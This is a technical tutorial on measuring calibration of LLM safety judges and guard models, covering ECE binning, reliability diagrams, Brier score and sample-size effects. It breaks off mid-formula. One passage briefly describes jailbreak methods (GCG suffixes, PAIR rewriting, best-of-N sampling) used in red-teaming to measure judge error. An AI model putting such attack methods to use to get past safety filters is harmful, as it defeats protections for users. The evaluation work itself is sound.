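# Expected calibration error for LLM safety judges: binning, estimation and reporting by category

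## What a safety judge's confidence is and what calibration asks of it

A safety judge is a language model that reads a prompt or a response and labels it safe or unsafe. Most judges can also give a confidence, the probability that the label is right. A judge is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the labels it gives at 0.8 confidence should be correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE), an average gap between confidence and accuracy.

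### The judges and their mistakes

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes the main uses of safety judges. Companies use them as filters around a chat system to block harmful requests and harmful answers. Researchers use them in red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. The judge decides whether each attack worked, and the share of responses it labels unsafe is the attack success rate. Judges also grade benchmarks, for instance by counting how often a model refuses.

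Some judges are guard models, such as Llama Guard, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard, which their developers fine-tuned for moderation. Others are general chat models that receive a grading instruction in the prompt and no special training. Either kind may judge a prompt alone or a response together with its prompt. Many guard models also output a harm topic after an unsafe verdict, but developers use different lists of topics. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares guard models only on the safe/unsafe decision, and most of the evidence on calibration concerns that decision.

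An example will help define the terms for a judge's errors. In a set of 1,000 responses, 100 are truly harmful, so the base rate is 10%. A judge labels 90 of the harmful responses and 270 of the 900 harmless ones as unsafe.

- Recall is the share of harmful items the judge catches, here 90%. The miss rate is the remainder, 10%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items it labels unsafe: 270 of 900, or 30%.
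- Precision is the share of its unsafe labels that are right: 90 of 360, or 25%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.25 × 0.90 / (0.25 + 0.90), or about 0.39.

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is 72%. A judge that labelled everything safe would be 90% accurate on the same responses but catch none of the harmful ones, which is why moderation papers tend to report F1 first. Precision also depends on the base rate. If 500 of the 1,000 responses were harmful and the judge kept the same miss and false-alarm rates, its precision would rise from 25% to 75%.

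### Where the confidence comes from

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a logit, an unbounded score for how well that token would come next. A guard model's verdict is usually a single token, so its confidence is there to read. Liu and colleagues keep the logits of the two label tokens, discard the rest, and renormalise so that the two probabilities sum to one:

P(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

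If the logit is 2.0 for "unsafe" and 0.5 for "safe", the exponentials are 7.39 and 1.65, so the unsafe probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or 0.82. The label is "unsafe" and the confidence is also 0.82. With the logits swapped, the unsafe probability falls to 0.18 and the label becomes "safe", but the confidence is still 0.82, because it is the probability of whichever label the judge chose. Renormalising matters when the model gives some probability to other words. If the probabilities over the full vocabulary were 0.72 for "unsafe", 0.16 for "safe" and 0.12 for everything else, the renormalised unsafe probability would again be 0.72 / 0.88, or 0.82. The arithmetic is the same for guard models that answer "yes" or "no", or "harmful" or "unharmful".

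The probability depends only on the difference between the two logits, and even a modest difference brings it close to 1. A difference of 3 gives 0.95 and a difference of 7 gives 0.999. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini as a fact-checking judge that had to answer in a structured format. On three public benchmarks, at least 99% of its answer-token probabilities exceeded 0.999, so its confidence was nearly constant.

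Anyone who runs an open-weight guard model can read its logits. For commercial chat models, access depends on the provider. Qi and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, Anthropic's Claude models returned no token probabilities, and OpenAI's reasoning models returned none when reasoning was on. According to *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026), Google's Gemini interface did not return token probabilities either, though the company's Vertex AI platform did for the same models. Dedicated moderation services return scores, but Liu and colleagues left them out of their audit because one cannot simply read those scores as probabilities.

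Where token probabilities are missing, the substitute that takes the least compute is verbalised confidence, where the prompt asks the model to state a number, usually from 0 to 100, next to its verdict. This works through any interface and needs no additional calls, but the numbers are coarse. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked the open model Qwen3-32B to classify the sentiment of sentences from a standard test set. The model gave eight different confidence values over the whole set, and more than half of its answers were exactly 95%.

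The other substitute is agreement among repeated samples. The judge answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its output, and the confidence is the share of runs that returned the most common verdict. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, settled on ten runs, which takes ten times as many judge calls and, with two labels, still allows only six values between 0.5 and 1.0. The method also needs a judge whose answers vary. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) notes that deployed frontier agents respond almost identically each time. If all ten runs agree, the confidence is 1.0 whether the verdict is right or wrong. Some interfaces also don't let users control the randomness. Qi and colleagues ruled out voting on GPT-5.4-mini for this reason, which left verbalised confidence as the only one of these sources they could use.

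These sources of confidence measure different things, and their ranking by calibration changes between models. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a single judge compared 490 pairs of answers. Its stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 0.12 across bins, compared with 0.27 for its token probabilities. Radharapu and colleagues, using about 10,000 human preference pairs, found that the better method depended on the model. For Qwen 32B, the ECE was 0.194 with verbalised confidence and 0.065 with majority vote; for Llama 70B, the figures were 0.121 and 0.223. None of these comparisons used a dedicated safety test set, so they don't show which source suits a safety judge. Because the source can change the ECE this much, an ECE is hard to interpret if the report doesn't name the source of confidence.

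### Perfect calibration, and two things it is not

Write ŷ for the judge's label, y for the true label and p̂ for the confidence. A judge is perfectly calibrated if

P(ŷ = y | p̂ = p) = p, for every value p that the judge gives.

A judge is calibrated if, among all the verdicts it gives with confidence p, a share p are correct. Calibration depends on the population of inputs, so the same judge, with the same probabilities, may not be calibrated on a different population.

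A stricter condition is that, among items given an unsafe probability u, a fraction u should be harmful. In a two-label task, this implies the condition on confidence, but not the other way around. Suppose a judge gives every verdict a confidence of 0.8 and labels half the items unsafe and half safe. If 90% of its unsafe labels and 70% of its safe labels are correct, its overall accuracy is 80%, which matches its confidence. But 90% of the items with an unsafe probability of 0.8 are harmful, as are 30% of those with 0.2, so the judge understates the danger in both groups. A check of confidence alone would miss these errors.

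Calibration is separate from accuracy and from ranking, which here means whether wrong verdicts get lower confidence than right ones. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Confidence values assigned at random have an expected AUROC of 0.5. Three invented judges, each with 100 verdicts, show how a judge can do well on one of these qualities and badly on another.

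| Judge | Right verdicts | Confidence given | AUROC | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0.99 every time | 0.5 | 9 points too confident |
| B | 80 | 0.99 when right, 0.95 when wrong | 1.0 | never right at 0.95 |
| C | 70 | 0.70 every time | 0.5 | perfect |

Judge A makes the fewest mistakes, but its confidence doesn't show which verdicts are wrong. B's confidence identifies every mistake, but only to someone who knows that 0.95 from this judge means "wrong". C's confidence accurately reflects its error rate but is useless for finding a particular error. A judge can therefore have an ECE near zero and still be one that nobody would want to deploy.

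Real judges show milder versions of the same split. On the held-out safety benchmarks of Lek and colleagues, Qwen3Guard was best at ranking harmful items above harmless ones, a related kind of ranking. Its largest version had an average area under the precision-recall curve of 94.06 out of 100, against 92.66 for LLaDA-Guard, but LLaDA-Guard had the lower average ECE, at 0.0875 against 0.1384. Lek and colleagues developed LLaDA-Guard, though their results favor Qwen3Guard on ranking. Qi and colleagues found a more serious ranking failure in three Qwen3.5 models, whose answer-token probabilities had an AUROC between 0.32 and 0.49 on fact-checking tasks, so the models tended to be more confident when they were wrong.

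### Decisions that rest on the probability

An operator who wants to block harmful prompts has to pick a threshold for u, the judge's probability that a prompt is harmful. If letting a harmful prompt through is nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the expected loss is 9u from passing a prompt and 1 − u from blocking it. The two are equal at u = 0.1, so the operator should block everything above 0.1. This rule depends on u matching how often prompts are actually harmful. If prompts scored at 0.05 are in fact harmful 20% of the time, the filter lets through prompts that the operator should block.

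An operator with enough labelled traffic can ignore what the scores mean and adjust the threshold until the miss and false-alarm rates look acceptable, so the judge only needs to order items well. But Lek and colleagues point out that the mix of harmful and harmless inputs in deployment is often unknown, and they used a threshold of 0.5 for every model. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard ordered items better than LLaDA-Guard (89.79 against 84.52), but its F1 was much lower (68.87 against 77.55) because 0.5 was a poor threshold for it.

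Sending a judge's least confident verdicts to human reviewers works if errors are concentrated among those verdicts, even if the confidence values aren't calibrated. Qi and colleagues tested this on three kinds of factual check in a recruitment company's system, with 364 to 473 verdicts for each kind. They derived confidence from the judge's written reasoning. Reviewing 17–23% of the verdicts caught 71–88% of the errors, but they set the cut-off using known errors, so the share caught would probably be somewhat lower on new data. Calibration matters for estimating how many errors remain in the verdicts that nobody reviews. If 1,000 of those have an average confidence of 0.98, the operator expects 20 errors, but there are 100 if the judge is right only 90% of the time.

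Attack success rates depend on the judge more directly. Let θ be the true share of harmful responses, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate. The share that the judge labels unsafe is then, on average,

θ(1 − m) + (1 − θ)f.

With m = 0.1 and f = 0.3, the judge in the 1,000-response example would report a success rate of 36% when the true rate is 10%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use these error rates in a worked case in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and show that such a judge overstates any true rate below 75% and understates any rate above it. They correct the bias with Rogan and Gladen's 1978 formula, which subtracts f from the measured rate and divides the result by 1 − m − f. Here, that gives (0.36 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.10. In practice, m and f have to be estimated from a human-labelled sample, and uncertainty in those estimates carries over into the corrected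 rate.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of judges on jailbreak outputs with 6,642 human labels, uses a simpler correction: it multiplies the measured rate by precision. In the running example, that gives 36% × 0.25, or 9%. This removes the false alarms but does not add back the ten harmful responses that the judge missed. The audit could not have corrected for missed responses, because people labelled only those that an automatic judge had already flagged.

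If a judge's unsafe probabilities were calibrated, the correction would be unnecessary, because the average of u over all responses would equal the true harmful share. Calibrated confidence does not guarantee this. The judge that was right 80% of the time at a confidence of 0.8 has an average unsafe probability of 50% on a population where 60% of the responses are harmful.

All of these uses assume that the judge behaves on new inputs as it did on the labelled ones, but new inputs may come from different categories. A category here is a group of inputs that can be defined without knowing the true label. Inputs can be grouped by harm topic (such as violence, propaganda or cybercrime), by attack method, or by the model that wrote the response. Among attack methods, the baseline is a plain harmful request. GCG appends a string of tokens optimised to make the model comply, PAIR uses a second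 language model to rewrite the request until it succeeds, and best-of-N sends many randomly altered copies of the request and keeps the most harmful result. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that judges' accuracy varied with harm topic, attack method and response model, so miss and false-alarm rates measured on one category may not hold for another.

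## How expected calibration error is computed from bins

A judge is perfectly calibrated if its accuracy equals its confidence at every confidence value it gives. Testing this at 0.8137 would require many verdicts with exactly that confidence. But token probabilities vary continuously, so almost no two verdicts share the same confidence, and the accuracy of a single verdict can only be 0 or 1. Researchers therefore group verdicts with similar confidence into bins and compare each bin's mean confidence with its accuracy.

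### From rain forecasts to language models

Weather forecasters binned their predictions long before machine learning. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song et al., 2021) reprints a table that Hallenbeck published in 1920. It sorts 123 rain forecasts into ten bins by forecast probability and gives the share in each bin that were followed by rain. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49% (53%), so those forecasts were a little too low. Later authors drew such tables as graphs, which became known as reliability diagrams because meteorologists used "reliability" to mean calibration.

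Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2015), in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, reduced the diagram to a single number and named it expected calibration error (ECE). They used ten bins to compare ways of correcting the probabilities of two-label classifiers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) popularized the measure in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, using 15 bins. They found that a 110-layer image classifier was much more confident than it was accurate, while the confidence of a small, older network roughly matched its accuracy. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, credits that paper with a surge of interest in calibration. Researchers have since proposed about ten new calibration metrics a year, and Lane's review covers 82. Most papers on safety judges still report ECE.

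### The formula and a worked example

The formula of Guo and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues apply unchanged to guard models, is

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

N is the total number of verdicts. Bₘ is the set of verdicts in bin m, and |Bₘ| is their number, so |Bₘ| / N is the bin's share of the total. acc(Bₘ) is the share of the bin's verdicts that are correct, and conf(Bₘ) is the mean confidence of all verdicts in the bin. The formula uses the absolute difference between the two, so overconfidence and underconfidence both add to the error. The sum runs over all the bins, and an empty bin adds nothing.

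Take an invented judge that has given 1,000 verdicts, in five bins of equal width. The gap in the table is confidence minus accuracy.

| Confidence range | Verdicts | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Added to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 40 | 0.55 | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.002 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 60 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.012 |
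| 0.9–1.0 | 600 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.030 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.049. More than half of it comes from the top bin because that bin holds 600 of the verdicts, even though its gap is no larger than the gap in two of the other bins.

Counting verdicts gives the same answer. In the top bin, a confidence of 0.98 implies 588 right verdicts out of 600, but 558 were right, which is 30 fewer. The other bins are off by 2, 0, 5 and 12, so the total across all five bins is 49 out of 1,000 verdicts, or 0.049.

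Over the whole set, the judge was right 851 times, for an accuracy of 0.851, and its mean confidence was 0.896. The signed gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, is 0.045. This is smaller than the ECE because underconfidence in the lowest bin offsets some of the overconfidence elsewhere. The signed gap doesn't depend on the bins, and unlike ECE, it gives the direction of the error. Lane lists it as the expected signed calibration error but subtracts mean confidence from accuracy, so a positive value there means underconfidence.

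ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose the analyst merges the lowest three bins into one from 0.5 to 0.8. The merged bin holds 200 verdicts with a mean confidence of 0.68 and an accuracy of 0.665, so its gap is 0.015 and it adds 0.003 to ECE. The three separate bins added 0.007. ECE therefore falls from 0.049 to 0.045, although the judge and its verdicts are the same. It falls because the lowest bin had two more correct verdicts than its mean confidence implied, and the bin from 0.7 to 0.8 had five fewer. Merging the bins lets the two extra correct verdicts offset two of those five.

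In general, merging bins can lower ECE or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. With a single bin, ECE equals the size of the signed gap, so this is the lowest value any binning can give. In the example, the merger already reduces ECE to this minimum because every remaining gap is positive. Opposite errors can also cancel between categories of input that share a bin.

Silva Filho and colleagues try coarser bins on Hallenbeck's forecasts. The pattern of low forecasts is still visible with five bins, but they judge that two bins lose too much information. Very narrow bins each contain too few forecasts to give a dependable frequency.

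### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, with one point or bar for each bin. A perfectly calibrated judge's points would lie on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). For the 1,000 verdicts, the leftmost point, at (0.55, 0.60), is above the diagonal, so the judge is underconfident in that bin. The next point, at (0.65, 0.65), is on the diagonal. The other three, at (0.75, 0.70), (0.86, 0.80) and (0.98, 0.93), are below it, so the judge is overconfident in those bins, which hold 90% of its verdicts.

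Guo and colleagues point out that a reliability diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds, so they print a histogram of confidence above it. Liu and colleagues do the same for guard models. Without the histogram, a reader would give the 40 verdicts on the left as much weight as the 600 on the right.

Some authors plot each point at the centre of its bin instead of at the bin's mean confidence. Silva Filho and colleagues warn that this can move the point by up to half the bin's width. The centre of the top bin is 0.95, but its mean confidence is 0.98, so a point at (0.95, 0.93) would show a gap of 0.02 when the real gap is 0.05. For a judge whose confidence is usually close to 1, this makes overconfidence look smaller than it is.

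Error bars help show whether the gap in a bin with few verdicts could be chance. If the verdicts in a bin are treated as independent draws, the accuracy of 0.60 in the lowest bin has a standard error of about 0.08, which is larger than the gap. In the top bin, the standard error is about 0.01, a fifth of the gap. The overconfidence on the right of the diagram is therefore well supported, but the underconfidence on the left could easily be chance.

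### Equal-width and equal-mass bins

The original definition of ECE left room for different binning methods, as *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) notes. Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues wrote only that they sorted the predictions and divided them into a fixed number of bins. Guo and colleagues used M bins of equal width, each covering 1/M of the range from 0 to 1, and most later papers did the same.

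Fifteen equal-width bins suit a task with many labels, where the most likely label can have a probability well below 0.5. With only two labels, the chosen label has a probability of at least 0.5, so every bin below that stays empty, as *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) also observes. Seven of the 15 bins lie entirely below 0.5, so the ECE of a two-label safety judge uses at most eight. The lowest of those eight runs from 0.467 to 0.533, and only its upper half is usable.

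In practice, a 15-bin ECE may be close to a one-bin ECE. When Liu and colleagues ran guard models on the prompts in WildGuard's test set, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts a confidence between 0.9 and 1. These verdicts all fall in the top two of 15 equal-width bins, which cover everything above 0.867. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports that most confidence values from image classifiers also fell into one or two of 15 bins, and it used 100 bins instead. If nearly all of a judge's verdicts share one bin, its ECE nearly equals the absolute difference between its average confidence and its accuracy, and readers can learn little from it about how calibration varies with confidence.

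Equal-mass bins avoid the crowding. The analyst sorts the verdicts by confidence and cuts the list into groups of the same size, so the bins are narrow where verdicts are dense and wide where they are sparse. With five equal-mass bins, the 1,000 verdicts fall into groups of 200. Everything below 0.8 goes into one bin, the verdicts between 0.8 and 0.9 form another, and the 600 at the top split into three. Suppose these three look like this:

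| Bin of 200 verdicts | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 0.955 | 0.88 | 0.075 |
| Middle third | 0.987 | 0.93 | 0.057 |
| Highest third | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.018 |

The equal-mass ECE is 0.045, slightly below the equal-width ECE of 0.049, because the verdicts below 0.8 now share a bin. The judge is most overconfident around 0.955, and its verdicts above 0.99 are much more dependable, a difference that the equal-width bins averaged away. Seeing this difference would help an operator decide which verdicts need no review. However, the equal-mass bins give less detail at low confidence, where one bin now covers the whole range from 0.5 to 0.8. Lane gives this as their main disadvantage.

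Each verdict has the same weight, 1/N, with equal-width and equal-mass bins. If a judge gives 60% of its verdicts a confidence above 0.9, those verdicts have 60% of the weight under either scheme. Only the boundaries between the groups change. *Socrates Loss* (2026) explains the appeal of equal-mass bins by saying that they give a more balanced score, whereas the fullest equal-width bins dominate it, but this balance is between bins and doesn't change the weight of any verdict.

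With equal-mass bins, the analyst still has to choose how many to use, as *Socrates Loss* acknowledges. That choice may matter less than it does with equal-width bins. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) cites two experimental comparisons in which the equal-mass versions were more robust to the number of bins.

Neither scheme works well for a judge that states its confidence in round numbers. When confidence is continuous, moving one verdict to the next bin has little effect on ECE, changing it by at most about 0.002 with 1,000 verdicts. But verbalised confidence clusters on a few values, and all the verdicts at one value move together. Guo and colleagues include a bin's upper edge in the bin, so with ten bins a confidence of exactly 0.90 falls in the 0.8–0.9 bin. Software that includes the lower edge instead puts every such verdict in the 0.9–1.0 bin. In the sentiment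 test by Merdjanovska and colleagues, more than half of Qwen3-32B's answers had a confidence of exactly 95%, which is a bin edge if there are 20 equal-width bins. Five equal-mass bins would have to split those answers across at least three bins, and the split might depend only on their order in the file. With so few distinct values, an analyst can avoid both problems by giving each value its own bin.

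### ECE on confidence and ECE on unsafe probability

ECE refers to two different quantities in two-label tasks. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) explains how this happened. The original version bins the probability of one fixed label and compares it with how often that label is true. For a safety judge, this means binning the predicted probability that an item is unsafe and comparing it with the share of harmful items. Guo and colleagues needed a measure for tasks with many labels, so they binned the confidence in the chosen label and compared it with accuracy.

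Papers still differ on which version to use for two-label tasks. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) uses the fixed-label version for binary classification, whereas Liu and colleagues use the version based on confidence and accuracy for guard models. The two versions can give different values for the same verdicts.

Suppose a judge reads 1,000 responses. It gives 500 of them a 0.9 probability of being unsafe, and 400 of those are harmful. It gives the other 500 a 0.1 probability of being unsafe, and none of those are harmful.

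- On confidence, all 1,000 verdicts are at 0.9 and fall into one bin. The judge is right 400 times among the responses it flags and 500 times among those it passes, so its accuracy is 0.9 and the ECE is 0.
- On unsafe probability, there are two bins. In the upper one the mean is 0.9 and the harmful share is 0.8. In the lower one the mean is 0.1 and the harmful share is 0. Each gap is 0.1, so the ECE is 0.10.

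The judge flags too many responses. Its probabilities imply 50 false alarms among the 500 flagged responses and 50 harmful responses among those it passed, but the actual counts are 100 and 0. ECE on confidence misses this because the extra wrong "unsafe" labels and the extra correct "safe" labels cancel when they have the same confidence. Silva Filho and colleagues describe calibrated confidence and calibrated probabilities for each label as equivalent when there are two labels, but this judge's confidence is calibrated and its unsafe probability is not.

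ECE on unsafe probability is always at least as high as ECE on confidence when 0.5 is an edge between bins, as it is with ten or twenty equal-width bins. Each confidence bin then combines two unsafe-probability bins, here the ones around 0.9 and 0.1, and combining bins can lower ECE but never raise it. A low ECE on unsafe probability therefore rules out a high ECE on confidence at the same bin width, but a judge can have a low ECE on confidence and still flag too much or too little.

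Some papers report a third figure, classwise ECE, which is the average of the fixed-label ECE over all labels. With only two labels, it adds no information when the bins are symmetric. If the unsafe probability is 0.1 too high, the safe probability is 0.1 too low, so both labels have the same ECE.

Expected calibration error should be computed on the unsafe probability when the judge's scores will be used to set a filter's threshold or estimate the share of harmful content. If the goal is to predict how many unreviewed verdicts are wrong, it should be computed on confidence, provided that missed harms and false alarms matter equally.

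### Maximum calibration error and the size of a gap

Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues also introduced maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. For the 1,000 verdicts, it is 0.06, from the bin between 0.8 and 0.9. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses, where the largest gap may matter more than the average one.

The weakness of maximum calibration error is that it does not account for how many verdicts a bin contains. If only 18 of the 40 verdicts in the lowest bin had been right instead of 24, accuracy there would drop to 0.45 and the gap would become 0.10. Those six verdicts out of 1,000 would raise the maximum calibration error from 0.06 to 0.10, but ECE only from 0.049 to 0.051. Lane warns that on small test sets the maximum depends heavily on where the bins lie. A reported maximum is hard to interpret without the number of verdicts in the bin that produced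 it.

Both measures treat a gap of 0.05 as the same error at every level of confidence. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026) object in *Beyond ECE* that the practical meaning of a gap changes with confidence. Between 0.7 and 0.8, the example judge's confidence implied 25 mistakes, and it made 30. In the top bin, its confidence implied 12 mistakes, and it made 42. The gap is 0.05 in both bins, but someone who relied on the judge's most confident verdicts would meet three and a half times as many mistakes as its confidence implied.

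Martin-Maroto and colleagues propose an alternative, the calibrated size ratio, which sums 1 / (1 − confidence) over the wrong verdicts and divides by N. A calibrated judge scores about 1, and higher values mean overconfidence. If every verdict had its bin's mean confidence, the example judge would score about 2.6, of which 2.1 comes from the top bin. The ratio is very sensitive to single mistakes. One wrong verdict at 0.9999 would add 10 to the score of a 1,000-verdict test, and the ratio is undefined if any confidence equals 1. Martin-Maroto and colleagues also argue that ECE gives too little weight to high-confidence predictions because most predictions have low confidence. Guard models give mostly high-confidence verdicts, so that argument doesn't fit them, but the point about relative error applies fully.

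### A judge with zero ECE, and the Brier score

Replacing every confidence with 0.851, the judge's overall accuracy, brings the example judge's ECE to zero without changing any of its 1,000 labels. All the verdicts then fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are equal.

Under the old confidence values, an operator who sent the 200 least confident verdicts to human reviewers would have caught 67 of the 149 errors. If every verdict has the same confidence, the operator can only pick 200 at random and would catch about 30. Lane makes this objection to ECE, as do Martin-Maroto and colleagues.

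The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, depends on both calibration and ranking. It is the average squared difference between each item's unsafe probability and its label, which is 1 if the item is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. An unsafe probability of 0.9 gives a squared difference of 0.01 if the item is harmful and 0.81 if it is harmless. Brier's original definition adds the squares for both labels, which doubles the score, and some papers still use that scale.

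The score needs no bins, so it doesn't depend on where bin edges are placed. It also avoids the choice between the two versions of ECE, because with two labels it is the same whether it is computed from confidence and correctness or from unsafe probability and harm. The comparison below again assigns each of the original judge's verdicts the mean confidence of its bin.

| Measure | Original confidence | 0.851 for every verdict |
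|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.049 | 0 |
| Maximum calibration error | 0.06 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | 0.118 | 0.127 |

The constant judge has lower ECE and maximum calibration error than the original. The original has a lower Brier score, because the information in its confidence reduces that score by more than its miscalibration raises it.

Silva Filho and colleagues explain how the score splits into two parts. Calibration loss is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. Refinement loss is the remainder, which arises because right and wrong verdicts share the same confidence, and relabelling the confidence values cannot remove it. The constant judge has a calibration loss of 0 and a refinement loss of 0.127, compared with 0.003 and 0.115 for the original judge.

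The small calibration loss is also why the Brier score can't replace ECE. In the top bin, the original judge makes 42 mistakes when its confidence implied 12, yet correcting every gap in the table would only lower its Brier score from 0.118 to 0.115. A reader who saw only the Brier score couldn't tell that anything was wrong with the judge's confidence.

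## How bin count and sample size move the estimate

An ECE computed from a test set estimates the judge's true calibration error, which cannot be observed directly. The true calibration error is the average of |c − a(c)| over all the verdicts the judge would give on the whole population of inputs, where a(c) is the judge's accuracy at confidence c on that population. Wide bins hide real gaps between confidence and accuracy, which makes ECE too low, and bins with few verdicts add gaps due to chance, which makes it too high.

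### Wide bins hide real gaps

Suppose a judge gives half the verdicts in its top bin a confidence of 0.92 and the other half 0.99, and it is right 95.5% of the time in both groups. It is underconfident by 0.035 at 0.92 and overconfident by 0.035 at 0.99. The bin's mean confidence is 0.955, which equals its accuracy, so the bin adds nothing to ECE even though the average absolute gap is 0.035. The two gaps would still cancel if the judge were tested on more inputs.

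Overestimates and underestimates cancel inside a wide bin. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove that with unlimited data the binned error never exceeds the true error, whatever the bins. For any set of bins, they also construct a population on which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. Inside every bin, the model far overstates the true probability half the time and far understates it the other half.

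Real judges are unlikely to be that erratic, but Kumar and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in an ordinary image classifier. They adjusted its confidence with a fitted curve, then measured its calibration error on 25,000 images using different numbers of equal-mass bins. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as high with finer bins. The large test set matters because on a small one, sampling noise would also make the estimate rise with more bins, even if there were no hidden gaps.

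### Small bins turn chance into error

If a perfectly calibrated judge gives four verdicts at 0.75 confidence, exactly three will be right only 42% of the time. Otherwise the bin shows a gap. Across all outcomes the average gap is 0.16, although the true gap is zero. These chance gaps don't cancel across bins, because ECE takes the absolute value of each bin's gap before adding them up.

The size of this effect follows from the spread of a proportion. If a bin holds m verdicts at confidence p and the judge is calibrated, the bin's accuracy has mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/m). When m is large enough, the accuracy roughly follows a normal distribution, and the average absolute deviation of a normal variable is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation. The expected gap in the bin is therefore 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/m). With n verdicts spread equally over B bins, m is n/B. Each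 bin has weight 1/B, so the average over the bins is the same as the expected gap in one of them:

noise floor ≈ 0.8 × s × √(B/n)

The noise floor is the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated judge. It is about 0.8 × s × √(B/n), where B is the number of bins in use, n is the number of verdicts, and s is the typical value of √(p(1 − p)) for confidence p. In a two-label task, a 15-bin ECE can use only eight of its bins. At a confidence of 0.75, s is 0.433, so the floor is 0.8 × 0.433 × √(8/50), or about 0.14, for 50 verdicts and about 0.02 for 1,725.

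| Verdicts | 1 bin | 8 bins | 16 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 1,725 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The table gives the floor at a confidence of 0.75. Halving the floor requires four times as many verdicts or a quarter of the bins. An ECE of 0.14 on a category of 50 verdicts at this confidence is not evidence of miscalibration, which matters because some published results for guard models are based on small subsets.

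Individual results also scatter around the floor. Under the same normal approximation, the standard deviation of a perfect judge's ECE is about 0.6 × s/√n, or 0.037 for 50 verdicts at 0.75, so roughly one perfect judge in twenty would score above 0.20. This standard deviation does not depend on the number of bins. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2022) reports the same pattern in simulations, where the variance of ECE fell as the sample grew but had no clear relation to the number of bins. Using more bins on the same data therefore raises the whole range of likely results without widening it much, and an error bar that shows only the scatter won't show that increase.

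Real bins hold unequal numbers of verdicts. If bin b has a share w of the verdicts and its own value of s, the floor is 0.8/√n times the sum of s√w over the bins. The example judge has an ECE of 0.049 on 1,000 verdicts, and its floor is 0.016. On a random sample of 50 of those verdicts, the floor would be about 0.07, which is higher than the ECE on the full set.

Subtracting the floor from the ECE would be a mistake, because chance inflates ECE only in bins where the true gap is small compared with its standard error. In the example judge's top bin, the gap is 0.05 and its standard error is 0.01. Chance might turn the gap into 0.04 or 0.06, but it will almost never change its sign, so the upward and downward errors still average out after taking the absolute value. The better calibrated a judge is, the more its ECE overstates its calibration error, and on small test sets this makes good and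 mediocre judges look more alike than they are.

The normal approximation is inaccurate when confidence is near 1 or a bin is nearly empty, and both are common with guard models. If a calibrated judge gives ten verdicts at 0.99, all ten will be right 90% of the time, for a gap of 0.01, and otherwise the gap will be at least 0.09. The average gap is 0.018, but the formula gives 0.025. A bin with a single verdict at 0.99 has an expected gap of 2p(1 − p), or 0.02, a quarter of what the formula gives. A common rule of thumb is to use the normal approximation only when a bin has at least five expected errors, which at a confidence of 0.99 takes 500 verdicts in that bin.

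### How many bins to use

More bins reduce the hidden gaps and raise the noise, so some number in between should be best. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, worked out how that number depends on the sample size. For equal-width bins, they prove that the average distance between ECE and the true calibration error is at most

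(1 + L)/B + √(2B ln 2 / n)

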